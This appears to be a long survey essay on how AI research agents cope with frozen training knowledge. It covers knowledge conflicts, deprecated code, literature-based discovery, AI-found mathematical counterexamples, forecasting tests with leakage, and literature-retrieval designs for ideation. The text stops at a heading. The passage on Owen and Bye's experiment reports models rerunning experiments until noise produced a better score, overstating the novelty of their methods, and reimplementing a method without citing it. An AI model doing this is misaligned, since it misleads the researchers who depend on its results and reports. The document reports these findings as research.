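Important new results are often surprising, so it matters whether models resist implausible claims. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) tested this by finding questions that a model answered consistently across several wordings, then giving it passages that contradicted its answer, some plausible and some absurd. For example, if a model attributed the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a boulder, a plausible passage might attribute them to Mars's gravity and an absurd one to a dance party.

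When the prompt asked for the model's own knowledge, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with a passage that agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% with one that contradicted it absurdly and 33.7% with one that contradicted it plausibly. Plausible contradictions drew it away from its memory far more often than absurd ones. When told to use only the passage, it was still about 31 points less accurate with absurd passages than with agreeing ones. Across the models, though, plausible passages had no consistent advantage over absurd ones on this task. No published result is as strange as these absurd passages, but models may show some of the same resistance to a finding that overturns a field's accepted view.

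That 31-point gap seems to conflict with Jeripity Venkata's results, where the models followed the document every time under a similar instruction. The tasks probably explain the difference. Jeripity Venkata's questions required little more than repeating a name from the document, whereas those of Sun and colleagues could require paraphrase or inference. When Sun and colleagues asked models only to copy a sentence from the passage, a conflict with the models' training knowledge hardly mattered.

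To generate research ideas, a system must combine new information with what it already knows, rather than only copy the new information. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, tested whether models could do this, using questions about cause and effect. For example, a model might be told that excessive rain causes deserts to expand, and then asked whether excessive rain promotes cactus growth. To answer, the model must accept the premise and add its own knowledge that cacti grow in deserts.

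GPT-4o and the reasoning version of GPT-5 scored at least 90% when the premise agreed with the models' existing knowledge and 60–75% when it added something new. When the premise contradicted that knowledge, their scores fell to nearly 50%, which is what random guessing would achieve. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 worked examples improved its scores a lot on premises that added information, but only slightly on those that contradicted its knowledge.

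These premises were false, so a model might reasonably have answered about the real world. GPT-5 is also more than a year old. Still, the test is closer to ideation than naming a film director is. It suggests that a model could summarise the June paper on cache compression correctly and then propose an experiment that assumes rule R is still best.

A model's written reasoning may not show why it fell back on memory. Jeripity Venkata's *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined 71 cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different instructions. The written reasoning for opposite answers was almost as similar (average cosine similarity 0.78) as for matching answers (0.82), compared with 0.14 for unrelated questions. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed the same facts about Tsutomu Seki's work as an astronomer and guitar teacher both when it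 partly accepted a document calling him a politician and when it rejected the document. Turning on the reasoning modes of Claude and Gemini didn't make their visible explanations match their decisions any more closely.

### Outdated libraries in model-written code

Code matters for research ideas because the implementation often determines which method an experiment uses and which baseline it has to beat. Staleness is also easy to measure in code, because library maintainers publish lists of deprecated interfaces, which are functions they advise against using and may later remove.

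Old code stays in circulation for years. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites a finding that programmers eventually replace only 22% of deprecated uses, so newly collected training data still contains many of them. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5, an older model, produced deprecated calls 37.4% of the time in one evaluation.

Much newer models also default to old code when they have only their training knowledge to rely on. Schmid and McDonald (2026), in *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills*, gave Google's models 117 coding requests involving Google's own Gemini libraries, and counted any answer that used an old library as a failure. Gemini 3.0 Pro succeeded on only 6.8%. When Schmid and McDonald added a short guide to the current libraries and a tool for fetching the documentation, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate rose from 28.2%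 to 96.6%, according to Google's summary of the test.

Supplying the information nearly eliminated the failures, which is strong evidence that missing knowledge caused them. But the test didn't require the code to work. The older Gemini 2.5 models also gained much less from the guide, and Lossfunk's six agents ran on one of those models.

In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) did run the code. They collected 270 changes to eight Python libraries, all newer than the training data of the 11 models they tested, and put each change in the prompt.

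| Information in the prompt | Code that adopted the change | Share of that code that ran |
|---|---|---|
| Short description of the change | 74.64% | 42.55% |
| Description and full documentation | 92.87% | 66.36% |

Models had more trouble with changes to an existing function than with new functions or replacements for old ones. With full documentation, 87.14% of the code used the changed version, and 58.19% of that code ran. Ashik and colleagues suggest that small changes to a familiar function conflict most with what the model has learned.

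Asking the models to reason step by step and then check their own code raised the share of code that ran by about 11 percentage points, mostly because of the check. Even then, 195 of the 2,970 attempts didn't adopt the change. About 32 of these used only the old interface, and about 82 left the change out. Another 781 attempts adopted the change but failed to run, most often because of wrong parameters. Clear reversion to old code was much rarer than misuse of the new code.

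Small failure rates add up over a project, though. If an experiment depended on ten such changes, each with an independent 93% chance of adoption, the code would include all ten only about half the time. Current models should do better, since the ones in this study were small or old, with training cutoffs before December 2023.

An old interface that still works is harder to notice because it produces no error. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) used tasks where both a current and a deprecated function would run. A memory-based method for adapting the model scored 74.39% when either function counted as correct, but its score fell by 29.27 points when only the current one counted. With retrieved documentation, the drop was 3.66 points.

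An AI scientist system may name a modern library in its plan but not use it in the code. Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, asked eight models to recommend libraries and then write code for the same projects. The recommendations only weakly predicted what the code used. The models also favoured established libraries, importing the numerical library NumPy for 192 of 305 tasks whose reference solutions didn't need it. These models date from 2024 or earlier, but the result is a reason to inspect an AI scientist system's code as well as its plan.

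### Missing knowledge and ignored knowledge

A model can produce the same outdated experiment whether it never received the newer information or received it and didn't use it. Checking the log of the model's input shows which happened. If the new paper or manual isn't there, the remedy is to supply it through retrieval or a search that the software runs automatically, so that the agent can't skip it. Telling the model more firmly to be up to date won't help if it doesn't know what has changed.

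If the information was in the input, a developer can rerun the task in a new session with only the request and the relevant document. If the model then succeeds, that suggests the earlier plans, the code or the length of the input interfered, and the system could start each stage with a clean input. If the model still falls back on old knowledge, retrieving more papers is unlikely to help. Explicitly telling the model to follow the document may help, and so may repeating the document's contents, which Sun and colleagues found worked about as well as adding a careful explanation.

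Software outside the model can also enforce the choice. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) describes a tool that replaces known deprecated calls after the model has written its code. A similar rule could have blocked the old Hanabi package. This approach works because someone has listed the outdated functions and their replacements. No such list exists for research methods, so the system would have to build one from recent papers.

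Models whose weights can be changed offer another option. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* tests unlearning, which trains a model to stop producing deprecated calls, but this also requires knowing in advance what is outdated. Adjusting the parts of a network that appear to favour memory over the input is less dependable. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites a finding that these parts can switch roles when the conflict between memory and input changes slightly.

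Sun and colleagues found that measures to make a model follow its input more closely helped when the passage should decide the answer, but could hurt when the model needed its own knowledge. A coding agent installing a library can safely follow the current manual, but an ideation agent still needs the background knowledge in its weights.

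## Can a model with frozen knowledge still propose something new?

A model with a training cutoff can still propose new ideas because researchers have never drawn every conclusion that their published findings support. Nobody reads more than a small fraction of the literature, and two findings that together support a new conclusion can go unconnected for years if they appear in journals with different readers.

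### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

*Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (Swanson, 1989) revisits the classic example, from 1986. Don Swanson had compared two groups of medical articles that didn't cite each other. In one group, 25 articles supported the claim that dietary fish oil changes the blood, for instance by making it less viscous. In the other, 34 articles suggested that similar changes might relieve Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which cold makes the blood vessels in the fingers close up. Nobody had published the conclusion that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

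Swanson's argument started a field called literature-based discovery. Call fish oil A, the blood changes B and Raynaud's C. Researchers look for cases where some papers link A to B, others link B to C, and none link A to C. A language model trained on both sets of papers would have both halves of the argument in its weights and wouldn't need a newer paper to join them. But 10,000 concepts form about 50 million pairs, and most unexplored pairs are unexplored for good reason, so the model would need a way to pick out the few promising ones.

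A controlled trial with 32 patients soon tested the hypothesis. Swanson took its early results as support, but the full report, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), is more mixed. After six weeks on fish oil, the median time before cold triggered an attack rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, which has no underlying disease, five of 11 on fish oil stopped having attacks in the test, compared with one of nine on olive oil. By Fisher's exact test, a split at least this favourable to fish oil would arise by chance about 12% of the time. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease didn't benefit. The idea was stale by 1989, but a system with training data up to 1987 could still have proposed the same trial that year.

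### New mathematics from old

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

Erdős's best arrangement was a square grid. On a grid with whole-number coordinates, a point well inside it has 12 neighbours at distance 5, because 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4², and the signs and order can vary. Shrinking the grid by a factor of 5 makes those distances 1. Larger grids allow distances with more such neighbours, and the number of unit pairs grows like n^(1 + c/log log n), where c is a constant. The exponent is above 1 but falls towards 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount. OpenAI's model constructed arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) unit pairs for a fixed ε above zero.

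Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, checked and simplified the proof. In their version ε is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed positive value is enough to disprove the conjecture.

The model combined known ideas. A grid point (a, b) can stand for the complex number a + bi, and the model replaced these numbers with points from more elaborate number systems. It needed an infinite sequence of such systems whose degree grew while one measure of their complexity stayed bounded. Golod and Shafarevich had shown how to build such sequences in the 1960s. Another step resembles a counting argument by Ellenberg and Venkatesh. The new idea was to let the degree grow without limit in this problem. This follows Swanson's pattern, but with much harder links between A, B and C.

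Thomas Bloom, one of the mathematicians who checked the proof, says that to find it, a person would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős believed, persist with unfamiliar number systems, and know enough of the relevant theory to see that existing results would complete the proof. Few people meet all four conditions.

His co-author Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty as roughly 2ᵏ + t, where k is the length in bits of the shortest useful hint and t is the time an expert then needs to finish. An expert without the hint could try all 2ᵏ hints of that length, which is 1,024 for 10 bits and about a billion for 30 bits. Gowers suspects that this proof needs only a short hint, starting with "look for a counterexample", and that a model with encyclopaedic knowledge and plenty of time is good at finding such proofs. If he is right, the result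 is weaker evidence that models can supply a major new idea.

Alon and colleagues describe the original proof as generated "in one shot", which doesn't settle whether the model worked from its weights alone or could also search the literature. A later run suggests that it didn't need to search. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), which describes a system of many cooperating agents, reports an attempt on the same problem using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. Over 15 rounds, the system carried forward its partial results and failed attempts and produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure as OpenAI's proof. But the people who set up this run already knew that the conjecture was false. Even a slight hint to try disproving it would have helped, since Gowers writes that trying to disprove the conjecture had never occurred to him.

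The other famous case is the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps built from polynomials, such as the map from (x, y) to (x + y², y). This map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how much it stretches area near each point, is 1 everywhere, and another polynomial map, from (u, v) to (u − v², v), undoes it. The conjecture was that a polynomial map can always be undone this way if its determinant is a non-zero constant. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. It's unclear what literature, if any, the model consulted, but a reader can check the answer just by computing the determinant and confirming that two different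 points land in the same place.

Fields like this suit frozen knowledge unusually well. A theorem proved in 1964 is still true, so a system can't mistakenly build on a superseded baseline. It can also discard its own bad ideas by finding the error in a proof, without a laboratory or recent data. The researchers also supplied the question. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* observes that AI's greatest mathematical successes have been answers to Erdős's problems, which come with a public record of whether anyone has solved them. An AI scientist system that chooses its own topic has no guarantee that its question is still open.

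### Inventing a training method

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) set a harder test. They asked two models to invent a technique for the later stages of training a language model, and compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Any method with a similar benefit would have been enough. They scored each method by the share of SDPO's improvement over a strong baseline that it achieved.

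GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the gain, but it slowed training, and its share fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared results after equal running time. Even that small gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 reached 2%, which is effectively no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until random variation produced a better score, and both overstated the novelty of their methods in their write-ups.

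SDPO's paper appeared in January 2026, the last month of Fable 5's stated training data, yet Owen and Bye treat it as unseen by the model. Two newer models had probably trained on it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO, without mentioning its source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. Neither matched the original result, and neither did Fable 5 when given the paper's full text. Some of the shortfall therefore comes from carrying out an idea, so the 15% and 2% understate what these models can think of. The test has only one target method so far.

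Fable 5 looked far better in a similar experiment with quicker feedback. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* tested 18 models without internet access on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The starting recipe took 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 got down to 2,726, closing 81.7% of the gap between the starting recipe and the human record, while Sol closed 35.9%.

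But none of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. The winning ingredients all resembled ones in the literature, and the better models were ahead mainly because they tested more carefully and retried ideas that had failed under an earlier recipe. Cutting off internet access didn't make the ideas more original, although Prime Intellect had done it partly because agents in earlier experiments seemed too focused on changes that other people had submitted.

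The contest also shows how quickly a baseline can become outdated. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) reports that an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 held the record at 2,930 steps. People have since lowered the record by 330 steps, so a model with training data from that month would aim to beat an old number.

### Open-ended questions

Neither contest required a model to decide what was worth finding out. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) came closer to testing this with Station, a simulated research community whose agents choose their own directions, run experiments and publish papers for one another. Du and Chung took three papers from ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and gave six agents without web access each paper's main question and experimental materials but not its results. Du and Chung had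 divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 parts beforehand, and a language model judged how many of them the agents' final reports recovered.

| Question, with conference year | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do game-playing agents form internal plans? (2025) | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Do language models' outputs have a simple underlying structure? (2026) | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
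| How do recurrent networks represent time? (2026) | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |

Codex Multiagent-v2 is OpenAI's system for delegating work among agents, and AI Scientist-v2 is a version of Sakana AI's system. Station's average was 62.7%.

The agents may have remembered some of these findings. One of Station's models, Claude Opus 4.8, has training data up to January 2026, well after the 2025 paper came out, and ICLR makes submissions public months before the conference. But memory can't easily explain Station's lead, because the rival systems ran on the same models. To keep agents on a difficult question, Station has one agent supervise the others and reject early changes of direction, and it requires each agent to periodically review its own work as an outside expert would. Without these features, recovery on the planning question fell from 75.8% to 57.9%.

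The questions themselves also helped, because asking whether an agent forms internal plans, and supplying one to examine, already points towards the discovery. Chung had also co-written the planning paper. Station's agents did poorly when they proposed other directions on that topic. One of the paper's authors rated 24 proposals that didn't overlap with its findings and gave 75% of them a 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly for focusing on minor details.

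Two other tasks had no target paper. One concerned subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait, such as a preference for cats, by training on another model's apparently unrelated output. The agents varied the rank of the low-rank adaptation, the inner dimension of its two small matrices, and found that the trait transferred best at intermediate ranks. They then restored a failed transfer by training only the early layers, which Du and Chung believe is new. The other task concerned vision-language models describing things that aren't in an image. The agents halved the output of certain components in the last two layers and raised correct answers from 28 to 35 out of 40.

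Human researchers published the finding about rank, and the principle behind the vision fix, after the agents' knowledge cutoffs. These tasks are therefore better evidence of discovery than the three rediscovery tasks, because the papers couldn't have been in the agents' training data. But a system working alone would have presented both results as its own discoveries. Research on rank has also continued. Du and Chung cite a July 2026 post by Lawrence Feng arguing that subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data.

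### Predicting which advances will happen

To choose a good research question, a system has to judge what is likely to work and what others will soon do. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested this ability with CUSP, a collection of 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. They asked six models four kinds of question based on these advances.

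One advance, published in December 2025, was a way to strengthen the pain relief of morphine and fentanyl in mice without increasing the drugs' effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered no when asked whether this would happen by that month, chose the wrong approach from four options, and predicted that the advance would come in November 2029. The fourth task was to propose a method, which a language model scored out of 10.

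These are the results for advances after each model's cutoff.

| Model | Will it happen? (chance 50%) | Which approach? (chance 25%) | Proposed method (out of 10) | Median date error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.1% | 79.2% | 5.04 | 6.5 months late |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.6% | 69.9% | 4.02 | 13 months late |
| DeepSeek R1 | 48.0% | 58.9% | 4.18 | 10 months late |
| GPT-4o | 51.9% | 53.0% | 3.26 | 26 months late |
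| GPT-OSS-20B | 52.6% | 46.6% | 3.86 | 12 months late |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.3% | 43.4% | 3.49 | 4 months late |

The models were good at recognising the right approach among four but no better than chance at judging whether an advance would happen. Answering no every time would have scored 57%. GPT-5.4's accuracy was only 1.2 percentage points higher on advances from before its cutoff, so the cutoff can't be the main reason for the near-chance scores. Some of the difficulty probably comes from the questions, which pair a narrow claim with a slightly altered version that didn't come true.

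A proposed method may also score low because it is original rather than bad, since the score measures how closely it resembles what researchers actually did. GPT-5.4's proposals got only 3.3 out of 10 on this measure. The models' feasibility scores were higher, ranging from 4.8 to 6.0.

The late dates are more worrying for an AI scientist system. If a model predicts a result for 2029 that was already published in 2025, the system will treat the question as open and may spend its budget repeating the experiment.

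Wu and colleagues then tested whether the models simply lacked information. They scored each model on 500 advances unaided, after a web search limited to material from before its cutoff, and after an unrestricted search. They call the gain from the limited search the knowledge gap and the further gain from the unrestricted search the forecasting gap. For dates, the score was e^(−0.1|Δt|), where Δt is the error in months, so a prediction that is off by 10 months scores 0.37. On advances after its cutoff, GPT-5.4 gained 0.07 from the limited search and another 0.44 from the unrestricted one.

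Older literature therefore helped, as it generally did across the tasks, but only a little. The 0.44 doesn't measure only poor forecasting, because an unrestricted search can find the published paper, and no forecaster could match that. A comparison with people is more informative. Given the same pre-cutoff evidence as GPT-4o on 100 advances in AI, people judged feasibility correctly 73.0% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the model, and chose the right approach 67.0% of the time, compared with 40.0%. They took part after many of the advances had happened, and although they had to skip any they recognised, some may have answered from half-remembered news. GPT-4o is also an old model.

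### How later knowledge leaks into a test

CUSP is a time-split test, which restricts a system to knowledge from before a chosen date and scores it on what happened afterwards. Researchers can get results quickly from such tests because they don't have to wait for new events, but the tests are easy to invalidate.

Suppose someone tests whether an AI scientist system could have come up with SDPO in December 2025 by running it on GPT-6 Astra and limiting its literature search to papers from before 2026. The filter keeps the SDPO paper out of the input, but it doesn't remove what Astra learned in training, which Owen and Bye found already included the method. If the system proposes something like SDPO, the test can't show whether it invented the idea or recalled it.

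Choosing a model with an earlier stated cutoff reduces this leak but may not eliminate it. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. By default, it responded that it had no information about any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. In October, newspapers had already discussed a November visit, so the answer may have been a guess, but later training stages can also add newer information.

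Search can leak later information even when the model's weights are old enough. Web pages change without changing their stated dates. In a search limited to January–September 2024, Paleka and colleagues found a page dated that January that highlighted a Nobel Peace Prize announced in October. Ranking leaks information more subtly, because later events can affect which pages a search engine shows, even if the pages themselves are old. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the pandemic.

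The same thing could easily happen with research papers. A little-read paper from 2024 may turn out to contain an idea crucial to a breakthrough in 2026, and new citations would then push it to the top of the search results. A system searching "as of 2024" would find it first, even though a researcher in 2024 would probably have missed it.

The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Paleka and colleagues point out that if someone in 2025 tests a model on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, the answer must be no, because she would have turned 100 only in 2026. At least 10% of the questions in one published forecasting set were trivial for similar reasons. CUSP's altered versions partly prevent this, because a model can't score well by assuming that every advance in the test came true.

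Paleka and colleagues suggest limiting leakage through search by keeping dated copies of the literature and ranking papers with an older embedding model or simple word counts, although this gives worse results. To limit leakage through the weights, it is safer to test on papers published after the model's release date than on those published after its training cutoff. Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September 2026, so a strict test in early December could use only three months of papers, though arXiv alone received about 125,000 in that time.

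The safest approach is to ask about things that haven't happened yet. Wu and colleagues do this with a set of questions they call the Time Capsule. One question was when a model would reach 83% on a test of computer use, given that the best score in April 2026 was 79.6%. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 83% in May, earlier than any of the tested models had predicted.

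## How do AI scientist systems bring current literature into ideation?

AI scientist systems mostly make up for outdated training knowledge by searching the literature. A search before ideation can shape ideas, repeated searches can revise them, and a search after ideation can only remove them. Many of these systems use Semantic Scholar, a free academic search engine that other software can query directly.

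### Searching after the idea

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version of Sakana AI's system. A person gives the system one or two example ideas and a small working program, such as code that trains a tiny language model on Shakespeare.

1. The system puts the program and all earlier ideas into the prompt. The model proposes another idea, with a title, an experiment plan and its own ratings for interest, feasibility and novelty.
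2. The model revises the idea in up to three rounds.
3. Once there are about 50 ideas, the system checks them one at a time. The model writes a search query, and Semantic Scholar returns the top ten papers with their abstracts.
4. The model either writes another query or decides whether any paper overlaps significantly with the idea. It has up to ten rounds.
5. The system discards the ideas that the model considers already published and runs experiments on the rest.

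The first two steps use no retrieved papers, so the ideas come from the model's weights and the program. In a run on diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise, Claude 3.5 Sonnet approved 49 of its 51 ideas, so the literature's only effect on that list was to remove two. Llama 3.1 405B approved 31 of its 51. Each model judged its own ideas, and these counts don't show whether the judgements were right.

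The model searches a live database, but it writes its queries from frozen training knowledge. Lu and colleagues tell the model in its prompt that a query works best if it can recall a paper's exact name or its authors. It can't do this for a paper published after its training cutoff, so it has to describe the topic instead, and it retrieves the new paper only if that paper ranks in the top ten.

After the experiments, the system searches again, in up to 20 rounds, to find references for its paper. If this search finds an earlier publication of the same idea, the system can cite it, but it has already spent its budget on the experiments.

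*Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) reports that most AI scientist pipelines include some novelty check, such as searching Semantic Scholar and having a language model compare the results with the idea.

### Searching once, before the idea

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) built an agent that reads literature before proposing research ideas. They kept the design simple because they used it to compare a model's ideas with those of human experts. The user supplies a topic, such as prompting methods that make language models more factual.

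1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a series of calls to Semantic Scholar. It can search by keyword, look up a particular paper or fetch a paper's reference list, and it chooses each call after reading the results of the previous ones.
2. The agent keeps the top 20 papers from each call and stops at 120 papers, which takes six calls if none of the results overlap.
3. The model scores each paper from 1 to 10. A good paper is relevant to the topic, reports computational experiments, and is interesting enough to inspire new projects.
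4. The agent picks ten of the top-scoring papers at random and puts their titles and abstracts in the prompt, along with six example ideas and the titles of all the ideas so far.
5. It repeats this until it has 4,000 short ideas on the topic.
6. It removes near-duplicates, meaning ideas whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.8. About 5% of the ideas survive, or roughly 200.
7. The model compares the survivors in pairs over five rounds, with one point for each win. The agent pairs ideas with similar scores, as in a chess tournament.

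A post-cutoff paper can now influence what the model proposes, but it has to get through several steps. Fetching a reference list always leads to older work, and the random choice in step 4 leaves each paper out of many prompts. If the agent drew from its best 40 papers, each would appear in only a quarter of the prompts.

The scoring in step 3 could be a bigger obstacle for some papers. Si and colleagues excluded surveys, position papers and analysis papers because people judge them so subjectively. Paper C in the cache example is an analysis paper, so this agent might discard the one paper that created the missed opening.

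The agent doesn't search again after step 2, so all 4,000 ideas depend on about six searches. Generating more ideas can't bring in a paper that those searches missed.

### Searching around a draft idea

A draft idea makes a more specific search query than a topic does. *SciMON* (Wang, Downey and colleagues, 2023) uses drafts this way, repeatedly comparing a draft with published work and rewriting it until it is different enough.

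SciMON starts with a description of a research problem and a term to focus on. It retrieves related problems and their solutions, and the model writes an idea of about one sentence, then revises it in a loop.

1. Embed the idea and retrieve the 20 most similar ideas from published papers.
2. Keep those with a cosine similarity above 0.6.
3. If there are any, add them to the prompt and ask for an idea that differs significantly from them.
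4. Repeat until no published idea is above 0.6.

Wang, Downey and colleagues asked five annotators to compare ideas before and after rewriting. For the best version of the system, 88.9% of the first rewrites differed substantially from the original idea, and 55.6% were more novel. Of the ideas rewritten a second time, 57.8% became more novel again.

Some of this novelty was superficial. One idea began as a model that predicts pauses to find the boundaries between speech units. Two rounds later, it was called Adaptive Speech Unit Boundary Detection and included attention mechanisms and reinforcement learning. These additions lower the similarity score whether or not they help with the problem.

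The loop also compared ideas only with papers from before 2021, whereas most of the GPT-4 version's training data ran to September 2021. It could therefore steer the model away from older papers it had overlooked, but not from papers published after its training data ended. The same algorithm could do both with a current index.

*ResearchAgent* (Baek, Jauhar and colleagues, 2024) used a GPT-4 version with training data up to April 2023 and chose papers that appeared after 1 May 2023, to make sure the literature was newer than the model's training data. The system begins with one core paper and adds papers linked to it by citation, keeping those whose abstracts are most similar to the core paper's. It also adds related concepts from a simple knowledge graph built from other papers.

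The model then writes a problem, a method for solving it and an experiment, in that order, with the literature in the prompt each time. Fifteen reviewing agents, five for each part, criticise the draft, and the model revises it. Scores stop improving after about three rounds of review and revision. If each agent makes one call per round, three rounds take 57 model calls: three for the first draft, 45 for reviews and nine for revisions.

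Baek and colleagues describe no new searches during these rounds. The reviewers are also language models, so if the initial set lacks a recent paper, their 45 reviews are unlikely to mention it. The choice of core paper also favours slightly older work, because in their experiments they required core papers to have more than 20 citations, and few papers collect that many in their first weeks.

### Planning the next search

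Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Nova* that searching with the idea's own keywords tends to return papers that don't help produce new ideas. In their system, the model first plans what it needs to learn.

Nova starts with one paper and generates 15 short ideas, drawing on the paper's references, a list of ten general strategies for scientific discovery, and recent papers that are getting attention on social media, forums and the code-sharing site GitHub. An important paper can attract this attention long before it accumulates citations, though the attention also favours well-known laboratories.

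In each round, the model writes a search plan listing fields worth exploring, and the system retrieves matching papers. The model then writes ten new versions of each idea and keeps three, so the 15 initial ideas grow to 405 after three rounds. The system groups these into 100 clusters and develops one full proposal from each.

Hu and colleagues tested the parts of this design by removing them and counting the resulting ideas that were both new and different from one another. Each version with retrieval fetched five papers at a time.

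| Version | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planning, no retrieval | 25.3 | 30.6 | 31.35 |
| Retrieval without planning | – | 42.4 | 44.1 |

Without retrieval or planning, the number of unique new ideas levelled off near 31. The model was rewriting its ideas with no new information and soon began to repeat itself. Retrieval alone raised the final count by about 41%, but the count still levelled off, probably because each search returns the papers closest to the current idea, the rewrite stays close to those papers, and the next search returns many of them again. Planning breaks this cycle by directing the search to different papers. Hu and colleagues report that the full system produced 3.4 times as many unique new ideas as a version without the planning framework.

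These results are for 2024 models, and newer ones may take longer to run out of ideas. The test for novelty was also lenient. An idea counted as new if a language model found nothing similar among the ten most relevant papers, but Hu and colleagues found those papers with the same retriever they had used during ideation. If the retriever missed a paper the first time, it could easily miss it again during scoring, and an idea that duplicated that paper would count as new.

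### Following citations forward

A search plan still depends on what the model learned in training. *Chain of Ideas* (2024), from a team at the Chinese company Alibaba and two universities, describes a system that can find new papers by starting from an old one.

1. The model writes three queries that approach the topic from different angles. The top result for each becomes an anchor paper.
2. The system asks Semantic Scholar which papers cite the anchor. It embeds them and picks the one most similar to the topic and the anchor's abstract. It then looks for papers that cite this one, and so on.
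3. It also works backwards. The model reads the anchor paper in full and picks the most relevant reference, such as a method that the anchor builds on or uses as a baseline.
4. Each chain stops at five papers. It can stop earlier if the model finds no valuable follow-up or if the backward search reaches a paper with more than 1,000 citations.
5. The model summarises how each paper in the chain advanced on the one before, predicts the next trend, and develops an idea from that prediction.
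6. A novelty check retrieves similar papers, and the model tries again if the idea is too close to them. The system then compares the ideas from the three chains in pairs and keeps the winner.

Step 2 matters most for overcoming frozen knowledge. A model trained on data up to January can't name a paper from June, but it may well be able to name an older paper that the June paper cites. The system can then follow the citation to the June paper without needing search terms that match the new paper's vocabulary.

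The order of the papers also gives the model information that an unordered set leaves out, such as which of two abstracts claiming the best result came later. But the model takes the last paper in the chain as the current state of the field. If Semantic Scholar hasn't yet recorded the newest citations, the chain ends early and the model predicts a "next" trend that may already have happened.

### The cache example in a filter and a loop

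The cache topic from the first section helps show how these designs differ. In that example, three papers appeared after the model's training cutoff. Paper A is about learned deletion, B is about compression, and C is about which layers use their cache.

A filter would discard learned deletion but probably pass the small adjustment to the old deletion rule R. This could happen even if the search returned paper B, whose abstract includes the result that compression uses half as much memory. The filter is prompted to check only for overlap, and paper B doesn't overlap with the adjustment.

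Now suppose that a loop like SciMON's, with an up-to-date index, starts from learned deletion. The similarities in the table are invented.

| Draft | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Similarity to C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict which entries to delete | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.38 | Rewrite to differ from A |
| Delete some entries and compress the rest | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.40 | Rewrite to differ from A and B |
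| Share entries between similar passages | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.42 | Stop |

Papers A and B both changed the idea, which neither could have done in the filter. With a stored index that ended in 2025, the loop could have stopped at the first draft. But the prompt presented paper B only as something to avoid, so the model moved away from compression and didn't have to use it as the baseline for its new idea. A developer could fix this by checking whether each retrieved paper already contains the idea and whether it changes the baseline the idea has to beat.

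Paper C never reaches the threshold, so this loop also misses the opening. A planned search could find paper C if the model wrote a query about how different layers use their cache. A citation chain could also reach it. Paper B includes a comparison with R, so it cites the paper on R, and if paper C cites B, two forward steps lead from R to C. But the system follows only one citing paper at each step, and the paper on a popular method may have hundreds.

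### Searching throughout a multi-agent run

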